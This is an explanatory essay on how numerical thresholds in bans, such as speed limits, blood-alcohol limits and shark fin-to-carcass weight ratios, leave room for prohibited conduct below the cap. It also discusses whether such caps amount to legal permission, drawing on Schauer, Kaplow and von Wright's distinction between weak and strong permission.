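# Numerical thresholds in bans, and whether a cap becomes a permission

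## What is a threshold proxy, and why do bans use numbers?

A threshold proxy is a measurable quantity that a law uses in place of the conduct lawmakers want to stop, together with a value at which the legal consequence changes. Speed limits and blood-alcohol limits are everyday examples. Fisheries regulators have used the ratio of fin weight to carcass weight to police cutting off sharks' fins and dumping the bodies, and the European Union imposes duties on providers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

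Some of the conduct that lawmakers meant to ban will usually fall below the threshold, and anyone who wants to continue can see from the published number how much they can still do. Whether the cap becomes a permission depends on how the law is worded, how people interpret it and what they do in response.

### Practice, proxy and cap

When a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, it wants to stop dangerous driving, which is the prohibited practice. Speed is the proxy, which an officer can measure from the roadside. Fifty-five is the cap, or threshold.

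A legislature can raise the cap to 65 and keep speed as the proxy for dangerous driving, or it can choose another proxy, such as the distance to the car in front. Arguments about limits often confuse these choices. The complaint that 55 is too low for an empty motorway is about the cap. But if the complaint is that exhausted drivers kill people at 40, the problem is the proxy, because any cap that lets traffic move would still allow exhausted people to drive.

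The slack is the amount of the prohibited practice that can continue while the proxy stays under the cap. On this road, it includes tailgating at 50, driving on bald tyres at 45 and driving at 54 in thick fog.

A proxy can also stand in for another proxy. A radar reading stands in for speed, which stands in for danger. A breath test stands in for blood alcohol, which stands in for intoxication, which stands in for danger. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, use these chains to argue that the distinction between an offence and the evidence for it is much less sharp than lawyers tend to assume. On their account, most regulation acts on an indicator of its real target, as red lights, minimum driving ages and bans on phoning at the wheel do.

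### Why lawmakers choose an indicator, and why a number

The idea is old. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wrote about what he called presumed or evidentiary offences, in which the law punishes an act because it is evidence of another act that is really wrong. His example was a 17th-century English law against possessing shipwrecked property whose identifying marks someone had painted over or removed. An honest owner might have hidden the marks, but most people who did so were concealing a theft.

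A modern case from Schauer and Zeckhauser shows why an inspector needs such help. Magazine retailers could return just the covers of unsold copies for full credit if they promised to destroy the rest. A dishonest retailer sent in the covers and sold the insides. Anyone at the newsstand could see that a cover was missing but not that the retailer had made a false promise, so New York made it a crime to sell a periodical without its cover.

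Proxies are also easier to enforce. An inspector could search every factory for ungrounded sockets and badly guarded machines, and a police officer could assess each passing driver's skill, tyres and state of mind, but both would be slow, and the officer's discretion would be open to abuse. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that, for a given enforcement budget, an easily seen indicator catches more wrongdoers for each innocent person it sweeps in. People also need to know in advance what the law forbids. A driver told only to drive safely has to guess how an officer will judge her driving, but she can check her speedometer against a posted limit.

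A missing cover already has most of these advantages. A number adds a scale. Two inspectors with working instruments should get the same reading, and lawmakers can set the limit anywhere on the scale.

Courts have often objected to indicators of either sort. New York's highest court struck down the magazine law in 1961 because it presumed fraud without requiring proof in the individual case, and Florida's Supreme Court reasoned similarly two years later about a ban on possessing spearguns. Schauer and Zeckhauser reply that ordinary trials make mistakes too, because proof beyond reasonable doubt is not certainty and eyewitnesses are unreliable. They admit that the errors can add up. If 99% of people who sell coverless magazines are committing fraud, and a court convicts when it is 99% sure the sale took place, the chance that a convicted seller committed fraud is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%.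 That leaves almost a 2% chance of punishing someone who committed no fraud. They answer that the seller had notice of the ban and could have obeyed it.

That seems a fair answer for people above the threshold, but it doesn't address wrongdoers who read the same notice and take care to stay below it.

### Rules and standards

A legislature could forbid dangerous driving without setting a number. Lawyers call that kind of law a standard and the 55 mph limit a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), the best-known economic comparison of the two, distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule forbids before anyone acts, while a court or official decides what a standard forbids afterwards, when it judges whether a driver's conduct was dangerous.

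The timing determines who pays. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out in advance where the line should go. Standards cost more to use, both for the person trying to work out what is lawful and for the adjudicator who judges the act later. A break-even point follows. Let a rule cost F more than a standard to write, and let each use of it cost s less. After n uses the rule is the cheaper of the two if

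n × s > F.

If setting a speed limit cost an extra $1 million in traffic studies and hearings but saved $20 each time a driver or court applied the law (both figures are invented), it would pay for itself after 50,000 uses. Drivers on a busy road would reach that number quickly. When conduct is rare or varies greatly from case to case, the savings may never cover the initial cost, and a standard is then the better choice.

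Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are about to do, their conduct is more likely to follow the law's content than it would under a standard, whose content is decided only after they act. This usually counts in favour of rules, but it also means that if a rule leaves a gap, people's conduct is likely to reflect it.

Rules and standards can each be simple or detailed. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when the detail is decided. A speed limit could vary with rain, darkness and the weight of the vehicle and still be a rule, because a driver could look up the limit before setting off. Some of the rough justice that people blame on rules comes from their simplicity, and lawmakers could reduce it by writing more complicated rules, though that would take more work.

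Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats the same contrast as a question of power. An officer who may ticket only drivers above 55 decides whether a driver exceeded that speed, but not which speed is unlawful or which speeders deserve to be let off. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" decides all of this. Schauer regards these as points along a continuum, and real legal systems mix them. A road code can contain a speed limit and also an offence of careless driving that applies at any speed. A general ban that still covers conduct under the cap is a residual standard, and whether one exists matters a good deal.

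### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A proxy can be over-inclusive, catching people who are not engaged in the prohibited practice, or under-inclusive, missing people who are. The possibilities for the 55 mph limit are as follows.

| | Proxy over the cap | Proxy under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice present** (dangerous driving) | Weaving through heavy traffic at 80: the limit catches a dangerous driver | Tailgating at 50: under-inclusion, and part of the slack |
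| **Practice absent** (safe driving) | A careful driver at 60 on a clear, dry, empty road: over-inclusion | A careful driver at 50 in light traffic: the limit leaves a safe driver alone |

A single rule can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A minimum driving age of sixteen, one of Schauer's examples, keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults drive. In a review of Schauer's *Playing by the Rules*, DeCew gives the drinking age of 21 as an example of under-inclusion, since some people over 21 cannot drink responsibly.

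Moving the cap mostly trades one error for the other. A limit of 45 would let police ticket the driver who tailgates at 50, but also many harmless drivers. To reduce both errors, lawmakers need a proxy that tracks danger more closely than speed does, or several proxies at once. Schauer and Zeckhauser would have them consider both how often each error occurs and how much harm it does. A loose rule may still be the best one available if tightening it would punish too many innocent people.

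On Schauer's account of rules, some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is close to unavoidable. He counts a generalisation as a rule when officials follow it even in cases where its purpose would support a different decision. If the officer excused every safe speeder and ticketed every dangerous driver below 55, the limit would be only a rule of thumb. Lawmakers therefore accept some mismatch when they choose a rule, even a well-drafted one.

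An official can also correct one of the two errors more easily than the other. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest step. Using the sign to keep out bears and pigs takes more authority, because the official is then adding a prohibition that nobody wrote. Schauer hedges this comparison, since it depends on whether one worries more about officials who do too much or too little, and on how far readers should infer that a legislature meant to leave out whatever it did not mention. Still, traffic enforcement shows the same asymmetry, since an officer may let a harmless speeder go with a warning but cannot write a speeding ticket for a dangerous driver who is under the limit.

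### Four legal jobs of a number

Legislatures put thresholds to at least four uses, and each has different consequences for the conduct underneath.

The simplest use of a number in a ban is to define the offence, as the 55 mph speed limit and the 0.08 blood-alcohol limit do. The prosecution proves the driver's speed or blood-alcohol level, and a driver over the alcohol limit is guilty even if he tolerates alcohol unusually well. Someone under the limit has not committed this offence, though he may have committed another.

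A safe harbour is a provision that declares conduct under the cap lawful. Suppose that, under the road code, nobody driving below the speed limit of 55 could be guilty of careless driving. The limit would be the same, but a driver tailgating at 50 would now have a defence.

With a presumption, the law draws a conclusion from the number unless other evidence overturns it. This can be hard to tell apart from an offence defined by a number, as two drug laws described by Schauer and Zeckhauser show. Illinois makes it a crime to possess cocaine with intent to sell and requires proof of the intent in each case, but lets a jury infer it from a large quantity. The defendant can try to persuade the jury that he was a heavy user stocking up. Florida law makes anyone with more than 28 grams guilty of trafficking, with no proof of any sale. A Florida defendant gains nothing by showing that the cocaine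 was all for himself, so the 28-gram line legally defines an offence. Schauer and Zeckhauser say that Florida presumes dealing from the quantity, which surely describes the legislature's reasoning but not the law's effect.

Last, a number can act as a trigger, which imposes duties without forbidding anything. Travellers may take as much cash as they like into or out of the United States, but they must file a report if they take more than $10,000. The offence is failing to report it. When a traveller named Bajakajian deliberately left $357,144 unreported, the government sought to take all of it. In 1998 a majority of the Supreme Court declined to infer that he was guilty of anything beyond failing to report the cash.

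Of the four, only the safe harbour expressly allows conduct below the number. The others leave that conduct outside one provision, which is a much weaker kind of permission.

### What "the cap became a permission" can mean

People who make this complaint may be talking about the law, about beliefs or about behaviour.

As a claim about the law, "a cap becomes a permission" means that the law allows what stays under the cap. A reader can check this by looking in the statute for a safe harbour, which would support the claim, or a residual standard, which would count against it. As a claim about beliefs, it means that people treat conduct under the cap as allowed, whatever the statute provides. A driver who tailgates at 50 and protests that he was within the speed limit is mistaken if careless driving is also an offence. He may still get away with it for years if the police never charge anyone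 with careless driving. The evidence for the claim about beliefs is what people say and what enforcers do.

The claim about behaviour is that conduct rises towards the cap. For example, motorists who used to drive at 45 speed up to 54 after seeing the sign. Testing this claim requires measurements from before and after the limit was introduced, or from a comparable road without one. Many cars travelling at 54 prove little by themselves, because the limit may have slowed those drivers from 65.

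Any of these can be true without the others. A statute may contain a safe harbour that nobody uses, and drivers may increase their speed to the limit while knowing that careless driving is illegal at every speed.

Goodhart's law is also relevant to behaviour under a cap. It holds that once people have a reason to hit a number, the number becomes a worse guide to whatever it used to indicate. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, was writing about monetary policy. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", in a volume that grew out of a conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

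*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account in Goodhart's voice reposted without a byline, gives the law's background. In the early 1970s, central banks targeted whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The account describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. It adds, as popular versions do not, that authorities who have set a target want to report success, so they may ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figure.

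Schauer and Zeckhauser give a version of this problem for bans. Broken windows may be a good sign of a dangerous factory, because careless owners neglect both windows and machinery. If regulators fine owners for broken windows, some will replace the glass and leave the machinery as it was. The condition of the windows is then a weaker sign of safety than it was before regulation. This failure differs from that of drivers who creep up from 45 to 54. Those drivers may well be more dangerous than they were, but their speed is still a sign of danger, and a lower limit might slow them down. A stricter rule on windows would only lead owners to replace more glass, without making the machinery safer.

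## How did a weight limit on fins leave room for shark finning?

Shark finning means cutting off a shark's fins at sea and throwing the rest of the animal back. Crews do it because fins sell for a high price and take up little room, while carcasses fill a hold that could carry more valuable fish. Fowler and Séret (2010), in *Shark fins in Europe*, put the wholesale price of frozen fins going from the European Union to Asia at €7 to €27 a kilogram, more than European shops charged for the best shark steaks.

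Few vessels carry observers, so officials rarely see the cutting. An inspector in port sees a pile of fins and a pile of carcasses, and has to judge whether they came from the same sharks. In 1993 the United States adopted the world's first finning ban, in its management plan for Atlantic sharks. The ban used weight as a proxy for finning, and capped the fins a boat could land at 5% of the weight of the carcasses. By the end of 2009 more than 20 countries, the EU and eight regional fisheries bodies had banned finning, and most of them used a similar ratio.

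### How many finned sharks fit under the cap

The cap leaves slack whenever a shark's own fins weigh less than the cap allows. Call the cap c, and let r be the natural fin ratio, which is the weight of one shark's fins divided by the weight of the shark. Suppose a boat lands N sharks, each weighing W. It may land fins weighing c × N × W. One set of fins weighs r × W, so the boat can carry cN/r sets, of which N belong to the sharks in the hold. For each shark landed, the number of finned sharks that fit under the cap is

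c/r − 1.

If a boat carries 100 sharks of 40 kg each, the catch weighs 4,000 kg and a 5% cap allows 200 kg of fins. If r is 3%, each shark has 1.2 kg of fins, for a total of 120 kg. The remaining 80 kg leaves room for the fins of 66 more sharks whose bodies the crew threw overboard. An inspector who weighs everything correctly will find that the boat complies, although its crew finned 66 of the 166 sharks they killed.

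This assumes that the discarded sharks were the same size and species as the others. A crew can earn more by keeping the most valuable fins with carcasses from other animals, which fisheries managers call high-grading. In early 2010, hammerhead fins sold for €27.50 a kilogram and the smallest blue shark fins for €7.17, according to price lists that Fowler and Séret collected from a Spanish processor. The spare 80 kg could therefore be worth about €570 or €2,200, depending on which sharks the crew chose to fin.

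### Five per cent of what?

The American rule of 1993 set the limit at 5% of dressed weight, the weight of the carcass without its head and guts. Fowler and Séret treat this as roughly 2% of live weight, which implies that a dressed carcass weighs about 40% of the living animal. On that basis, the 100 sharks weigh 1,600 kg in port and the cap allows 80 kg of fins. Their fins weigh 120 kg if r is 3%, so a crew that kept every carcass and every fin would be 40 kg over the limit. If d is dressed weight as a share of live weight, the slack becomes cd/r − 1, which is negative for any shark whose fins exceed 2% of its live weight.

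American crews could usually stay under the 5% cap because they kept only the most valuable fins and left the heavy upper part of the tail. Observers who weighed fins and carcasses from more than 27,000 sharks of 28 species between 1994 and 2002 found an overall ratio of 4.9% of dressed weight. At that average, a boat could fin only two sharks for every 100 it landed. But government scientists had measured ratios of 2.53% for silky sharks and 5.33% for sandbar sharks, so a boat landing only silky sharks could fin almost one more for each one it landed, while a boat landing only sandbar sharks could exceed the limit without finning any. Officials chose a cap near the top of the range because the large-finned sandbar dominated the catch. *A global review of species-specific shark-fin-to-body-mass ratios and relevant legislation* (Biery and Pauly, 2012) traces the 5% figure to an examination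 of just 12 sandbar sharks.

Early drafts of the EU's 2003 regulation limited fins to 5% of a shark's dressed weight, which is its weight after beheading and gutting. Lawmakers kept the 5% but applied it to live weight, to accommodate fleets that kept the whole tail and left a good deal of flesh on the fins. Fowler and Séret calculate that 5% of live weight equals 11% to 15% of dressed weight, and they found no higher legal ratio anywhere. The live-weight limit was also hard to check, because an inspector in port has no whole shark to weigh and must rely on the vessel's logbook or a conversion factor.

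The disagreement then spread to the high seas. In 2004 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which also makes rules for the sharks that tuna fleets catch, limited fins to 5% of "the weight of sharks on board". The wording didn't specify live or dressed weight, so that both the American and European rules could satisfy it. Under live weight, the looser reading, a crew that kept only neatly trimmed primary fins could have the fins of two or three sharks on board for every carcass.

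ICCAT also did not specify whether the fins had to be wet. Fowler and Séret cite American government figures in which a blue shark's fins make up 2% of its whole weight when wet and 0.6% when dried. Eight dried sets would then weigh 4.8% as much as one whole shark, so a crew that dried its fins on deck could discard seven sharks out of eight and still meet the limit. But Biery and Pauly averaged several studies and found that dried fins keep 43% of their wet weight, in which case between five and six sets would fit under the cap.

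The table applies the formula to several of these ratios, again taking dressed weight as 40% of live weight. The entry for blue sharks with crudely cut fins uses the 6.4% average from Spanish and Portuguese landings.

| Fins on board | Fin ratio (r), share of live weight | Finned sharks that fit per 100 landed: cap at 5% of live weight | Finned sharks that fit per 100 landed: cap at 5% of dressed weight |
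|---|---|---|---|
| Blue shark, whole tail and crude cut | 6.4% | None; already over the cap | None; already over the cap |
| Average of 50 species | 3.0% | 66 | None; already over the cap |
| Blue shark, US Atlantic fishery | 2.16% | 131 | None; slightly over the cap |
| Shortfin mako, US Atlantic fishery | 1.77% | 182 | 12 |
| Blue shark, dried fins | 0.6% | 733 | 233 |

These figures measure how much finning the cap could hide. Nobody knows how much it did hide, as Fowler and Séret acknowledge, because inspections at sea were rare and most ICCAT members had not reported on their compliance. The European Commission reviewed the EU regulation in 2005 and concluded that, with proper enforcement, it left no loophole for significant undetected finning. The arithmetic makes that conclusion hard to accept where crews trimmed their fins, though it can't prove that any particular crew was finning.

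### What researchers found when they weighed the fins

Biery and Pauly collected ratios of fin weight to live weight from 17 sources covering 50 species. The average was 3.0%, and 42 of the 50 species fell below 5%. The lowest was 1.06%, for the nervous shark, and the highest was 10.9%, for the smalltooth sawfish. Both figures come from a single animal. Ten species in all had either a sample of one fish or no reported sample size, which Biery and Pauly counted as one.

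The averages by country rest on larger samples and differ almost as strikingly:

| Country | Sharks in the sample | Average fin ratio, share of live weight |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 186 | 1.52% |
| United States | 752 | 2.03% |
| Spain | 3,884 | 5.62% |
| Portugal | 739 | 6.06% |

Part of the gap comes from the mix of species. Most of the rest comes from which fins a crew keeps and how it cuts them.

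Fowler and Séret summarise a 2007 review by Hareide and colleagues of published ratios of fin weight to body weight. Blue sharks had the highest average ratio among European landings. Their fins made up 6.4% of live weight and 14% of dressed weight in the two sets of European data that Fowler and Séret use, which come from that review and a later survey in Spain. These percentages were about three times what other fleets obtained from the same species. Deep-water sharks were at the low end, with ratios of 1.6% when crews kept only the tail fin and 3.6% when they kept all the fins. A workshop behind the review concluded that a ratio was usually an inadequate tool, and that only landing sharks with their fins attached would reliably prevent finning.

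Santana-Garcon, Fordham and Fowler (2012) studied blue sharks that the Spanish longline fleet landed at Vigo and found that the fin-to-carcass ratio differed significantly with the set of fins and the method of cutting, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *New studies about the problems with shark fin to carcass ratio limits* reports. Fowler and Séret had early results from this work. The tail made up almost 44% of the weight of each shark's fins. Its upper lobe and the stump at its base, which many other fleets throw away, made up about 35% of the total, and the small secondary fins added another 11%.

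### The fleets' reply

Spain and Portugal argued that the EU cap was too strict for their boats. Portugal cited a study from the waters around the Azores that supported a ratio of 6.6%. Spain asked for separate ratios for separate fisheries in every annual report from 2004 to 2008. Some fishermen complained that the cap forced them to throw legitimate fins into the sea.

Measurements supported them. Mejuto and colleagues (2009), whose results Fowler and Séret report, studied 45 Spanish vessels and found that a blue shark's fins could make up 3% to 12% of its weight. Vessel averages ranged from 5% to 8%. A crew averaging 8% would land 320 kg of fins with 100 sharks of 40 kg, exceeding the 200 kg allowance without finning any. Only eight species in Biery and Pauly's review exceeded 5%, but one was the blue shark, which made up about 80% of the sharks in the EU's open-ocean catch.

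Fowler and Séret attribute the extra weight largely to how crews cut the fins. Some crews left meat on the fins because they expected to earn more by weight, though buyers probably paid less for badly trimmed ones. If the Vigo fleet had left out the upper tail, the stump and the secondary fins, its ratio would have fallen from 6.4% to about 3.5%. The same boats, catching the same species, could then have finned more than 40 additional sharks for every 100 they landed without exceeding the cap.

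I think this is a worse problem than variation between species, because the crew can change r. A single cap was too tight for a boat that cut crudely and did no finning, but generous to a boat that trimmed neatly and did fin. Only the honest crew had reason to complain to its government. The EU moved from dressed to live weight to help crews that cut crudely, but the change gave the most extra room to crews that didn't need it.

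A regulator could set several ratios instead of one. Costa Rica tried this in 2003, with limits from 7.7% to 12.7% depending on the cut. South Africa allowed its own fleet 8% of dressed weight and foreign vessels 5%, because the domestic boats cut away more of the carcass at sea. Biery and Pauly consider a ratio for each species logical but unworkable. Inspectors would have to identify the species of finless carcasses and detached fins, and officials would have to revise the ratios whenever the market changed how crews cut the sharks.

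### Keeping the fins on the shark

Under the fins-naturally-attached rule, crews must bring sharks to port with the fins still joined to the body by their own tissue. A loose fin on board is itself a violation. Crews can no longer use slack in the weight formula to keep fins from discarded sharks, and nobody has to weigh anything or settle on a ratio. Inspectors can also identify the species more easily. A crew might still pass fins to another ship before reaching port, but it would be evading the rule rather than using a margin the rule allowed.

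Fishing companies objected that frozen sharks with stiff, protruding fins were dangerous to handle and wasted space. Costa Rican crews solved this by slicing partly through each fin and folding it flat against the body before freezing.

Costa Rica required attached fins in 2001, replaced that rule with ratios in 2003, and returned to attached fins in a 2005 law that carried a two-year prison sentence. The fisheries agency then interpreted "attached" to include fins that a crew had cut off and tied back on. The Attorney General rejected this interpretation because a crew could tie extra fins to a body or put large fins on a small shark. The agency appealed twice and lost both times, and the rule took full effect in August 2006.

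The United States moved more gradually. According to NOAA's *A guide to landing shark species with fins naturally attached*, the 1993 ratio covered managed sharks in the Atlantic, and a 1999 plan extended the finning ban there to every shark species. The Shark Finning Prohibition Act of 2000 then extended the ban to all US federal waters and to American vessels on the high seas. Regulators required attached fins in the Atlantic from 2008, and the Shark Conservation Act of 2010 did so nationally. Baker (2015), in *Plight of an Ocean Predator*, notes that the 2010 Act still kept a modified 5% figure as a rebuttable presumption.

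Congress also made an exception for smooth dogfish, a small Atlantic shark. Crews may remove its fins at sea if the fins weigh no more than 12% of the carcasses. Biery and Pauly list the natural ratio as 1.69% of live weight, based on only six fish. If a dressed dogfish weighs 40% to 50% of a live one, a crew could fin and discard roughly two dogfish for each one it lands and still meet the 12% cap. NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency in charge, defends the exception by arguing that the meat is worth almost as much as the fins, so crews have little reason to dump the bodies. That is a fair point about dogfish, but it doesn't cover other species whose fins might be mixed in. Shiffman (2014), in *Progress*, quotes Sonja Fordham of Shark Advocates International raising that risk.

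The EU began by prohibiting the removal of fins on board in Regulation 1185/2003, but member states could issue special fishing permits to vessels that had justified the need to process fins and bodies separately. The 5% limit applied to permit holders, who could land the fins in one port and the carcasses in another. Spain issued 182 permits for 2003 and 198 for 2004, and vessels holding them took 87% of the Spanish fleet's shark catch between 2003 and 2005. France issued none, at the request of its fishing industry.

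Regulation 605/2013 banned removing fins on board but still allowed crews to cut them partially and fold them, according to a 2025 filing with the IATTC, the tuna commission for the eastern Pacific. It took effect on 6 July 2013, according to Infobae's *La UE celebra un acuerdo “histórico” para frenar el cercenamiento de aletas* (2026). The industry's position also changed, and in *Fins naturally attached policy* (2025) the fishing-industry bodies Europêche and UAPF asked ICCAT to impose the same rule on everyone else. Their boats already had to keep the fins on, so they had little to gain from a looser rule for their competitors.

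### Which fisheries bodies still use a ratio?

ICCAT still applied its 5% limit in 2025 and 2026. Its members agreed to replace it in November 2026, after an effort that the Shark League's *Atlantic Tuna Commission Takes Inadequate Wait-and-See Approach to Shark Conservation* (2026) describes as lasting 18 years. Japan, which had repeatedly blocked the change, led the compromise.

From 1 January 2027, crews must land fresh sharks with their fins naturally attached. Crews who freeze their catch may still cut the fins off if they tie them to the carcass or tag them so that an inspector can match the two. According to Infobae, this exception runs until at least 1 January 2029 and continues to 2030 if two countries have used it every year. If three or more have done so, ICCAT will decide in 2029 whether to keep it. The European Commission's account, in Europa Press' *Bruselas ve un "importante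 avance" en el acuerdo de la ICCAT*, gives only 2030 as the date for frozen sharks, which makes the end of the exception sound more certain than it is.

Tagging fins or tying them to carcasses prevents crews from landing the extra fins that a weight limit allowed, since each set of fins needs a body. A crew could still match valuable fins to a cheap carcass, and this opportunity for high-grading led Costa Rica's Attorney General to reject tied fins. The European Commission's *EU secures landmark ICCAT agreement to end shark finning in the Atlantic* (2026) called the deal a breakthrough. Down To Earth's *Atlantic tuna commission agrees on shark finning rules* (2026) reports that Fordham called it overly complicated and risky.

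Humane World for Animals' *National laws, multi-lateral agreements, regional and global regulations on shark protection* (2019) lists the 5% ratio at the IATTC and at the commissions for the Indian Ocean, the south-east Atlantic and the western and central Pacific. The Mediterranean and north-east Atlantic bodies had by then prohibited removing fins at sea. The list is too old to show what each body requires now. A 2026 proposal to amend the IATTC's shark resolution cites scientific advice to adopt a fins-attached measure, so the matter was evidently still open there.

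### Stopping finning and catching fewer sharks

The EU's 2003 regulation banned finning partly as a way to reduce shark deaths. A finning ban can do this indirectly because carcasses fill the hold. By weight, a hold with room for 100 sharks of 40 kg each could instead carry the fins of more than 3,000. A crew that has to keep the bodies must return to port much sooner or stop catching sharks.

But a crew that can sell the meat may keep fishing for sharks, and the fins-attached rule doesn't limit how many trips it makes. Finning bans reduce waste and help managers count the catch. Shiffman, a marine biologist, points out that they don't necessarily reduce the number of sharks a fishery kills and aren't really meant to. NOAA Fisheries relies on quotas and on bans on keeping particular species to limit the catch itself.

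At its 2026 meeting, ICCAT tightened the finning rule but agreed no new protection for blue sharks. Blue sharks account for about 85% of reported shark catches in the Atlantic, according to figures from the conservation group Pro Wildlife in Rhein-Zeitung's *Haischutzkonferenz*. A long-term plan for managing them failed after the EU and the United States disagreed over whether to include shortfin makos. ICCAT kept its ban on retaining makos from the North Atlantic, where fishing had severely depleted the population.

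Even when a ban forbids keeping a species, port inspectors cannot count every death, because a shark can die on the line and be thrown back whole. Between 2016 and 2024, most ICCAT members reported no shark discards, including four of the ten with the largest shark catches. The Shark League considers those reports implausible.

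## Does the law treat staying under the number as permission?

The US Shark Finning Prohibition Act of 2000 made finning itself an offence and used the 5% figure only as evidence. Fins above that weight raised a rebuttable presumption that the crew had finned sharks, but Congress wrote no matching presumption in favour of crews below it. A crew that finned 66 sharks out of 166 and kept its fins within the limit would pass a weight check but could still have broken the law. If an observer had filmed the cutting, the weights would have been no defence.

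Other laws treat conduct under the cap more generously. Legal philosophers have a distinction that helps to sort them.

### Weak and strong permission

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), separates two senses of "permitted" in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if the authority has not forbidden it. It is strongly permitted if the authority has also made it subject to a norm, which roughly means that the authority considered the act and decided to allow it. Many weakly permitted acts are ones that no lawmaker has considered.

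Von Wright had earlier held that permission was just the absence of a prohibition. He gave up this view partly because nobody can list all possible acts in advance. People could not get drunk until somebody discovered how to make alcohol. A ruler who had never heard of alcohol had not forbidden drunkenness, but it would be odd to say he had allowed it. Von Wright therefore did not count weak permission, the mere absence of a prohibition, as a norm.

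He also thought strong permissions varied in strength. In the weakest kind, the authority tolerates an act and will not interfere with it. If the authority also forbids other people to prevent the act, the person has what von Wright calls a right. If it orders somebody to make the act possible, the person has a claim. A constitutional right to work does little for an unemployed man if no employer has a job for him or a duty to find him one.

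Three imaginary road codes all forbid driving above 55 mph. Code A contains no other rule. Code B also has an offence of careless driving, which applies at any speed. Code C also has a clause declaring that anyone driving at 55 or below is driving lawfully. Suppose a motorist tailgates at 50. Under Code A he has a weak permission, under Code B he is breaking the law, and under Code C he has a strong permission. The speed limit is the same in all three codes, so his legal position depends on what else each code contains.

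In symbols, the speed limit provides that for every speed s,

if s > 55, driving at s is forbidden.

A ban on driving faster than 55 does not imply that driving at 50 is allowed. That conclusion also requires the premise that no other rule forbids it. Logicians call the mistake of leaving out that premise denying the antecedent. For example, rain makes a street wet, but the absence of rain doesn't prove that the street is dry, because a pipe may have burst.

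Neither Code A nor Code C lets the police charge the tailgater, but the codes differ once a later legislature or city council makes tailgating an offence. The new offence fills a gap in Code A, but it contradicts an existing clause in Code C, and a court has to decide whether the offence or the clause prevails. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, two Argentine legal philosophers who developed von Wright's distinction in *Normative Systems* (1971) and later work, saw this as a reason to take permissive norms seriously. Such a norm can cancel an earlier prohibition, and if it comes from a higher authority, it can stop a lower one from imposing a new prohibition.

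They also used the distinction to analyze the maxim that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. In the weak sense of "permitted", the maxim is trivially true, because it means only that what is not prohibited is not prohibited. In the strong sense, it means that the authority has licensed everything it left unmentioned, which is true only in a legal system that contains a norm to that effect.

The Danish jurist Alf Ross doubted that permissive norms were a separate kind of norm, because they seemed to him only to make exceptions to prohibitions. Monti (2013), in *Sin permiso*, finds Alchourrón and Bulygin's replies unsatisfactory and concludes that, unless someone offers better reasons, philosophers should abandon both the concept and the distinction. The dispute has limited practical importance for someone reading a cap. Ross would describe the clause in Code C as an exception to any ban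 on bad driving, but a lawyer advising the tailgater would still have to find out whether the code contained such a clause.

### Why readers infer permission anyway

Lawyers call the inference from "driving over 55 is forbidden" to "driving at 55 or under is allowed" an a contrario argument. Its premise is that the legislature's silence about lower speeds was deliberate, because lawmakers could have set a lower limit if they had wanted to forbid driving at 50.

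People reason this way in ordinary conversation, usually correctly. A parent who reads on a museum notice that children under 12 enter free expects to pay for a 13-year-old, although the notice doesn't mention that charge. The parent assumes that if entry were free for everyone, the museum would have said so.

Someone who stays under a cap does not commit the offence that the cap defines, but may still break another law. A motorist driving at 50 may not be speeding, for example, but the legislature may have dealt with other kinds of bad driving elsewhere. The argument that a cap permits what lies beneath it is stronger if lawmakers meant the number to settle the whole matter. A code with separate limits for rain, darkness and heavy lorries looks more like a complete settlement than a single figure does, so refining a cap can strengthen that argument.

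The criminal law principle *nullum crimen sine lege*, no crime without a law, gives readers another reason. Courts should not punish conduct that no law clearly prohibited beforehand, and American courts often resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Von Wright distinguishes two readings of the principle. It can limit the authority's right to punish, which protects the driver without permitting what he did. Or it can be a norm that permits everything not already forbidden, which closes the legal system so that every act is either forbidden or permitted. Neither reading helps the tailgater under Code B, because a law there had already forbidden careless driving.

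Von Wright shows that a legal system cannot simply reverse the principle and forbid everything it has not permitted. If its rules did not cover an act, such a system would forbid both doing it and not doing it. Licensing laws use a narrower version that works. Nobody may sell a new medicine without approval, but everyone is free not to sell one.

The requirement that laws be clear limits the general rules a legislature can apply below a cap. After Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required only that drivers go at a reasonable and prudent speed. An officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving 85 mph, and in 1998 Montana's Supreme Court struck down the speed rule as too vague, because drivers could not tell which speeds were unlawful and each officer could decide for himself. In a companion case, the court upheld Stanko's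 conviction for reckless driving. A ban in general words can therefore survive, but it must describe conduct that a driver could recognise as forbidden. Montana adopted a 75 mph limit in 1999.

### Drink-driving below the limit

Drink-driving law is the closest real counterpart to Code B. California makes it an offence to drive with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08% or more, which depends only on the test result. Driving under the influence of alcohol is a separate offence with no minimum level, so a driver at 0.06% who drifts across lanes and fails a roadside sobriety test can still be guilty of that offence.

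The test result still matters to the impairment charge. Below 0.05%, California law presumes that the driver was not under the influence, and the prosecution has to overcome this with other evidence. Between 0.05% and 0.08%, there is no presumption either way, and the jury weighs the reading along with the other evidence. At 0.08% or above, the law presumes that the driver was under the influence.

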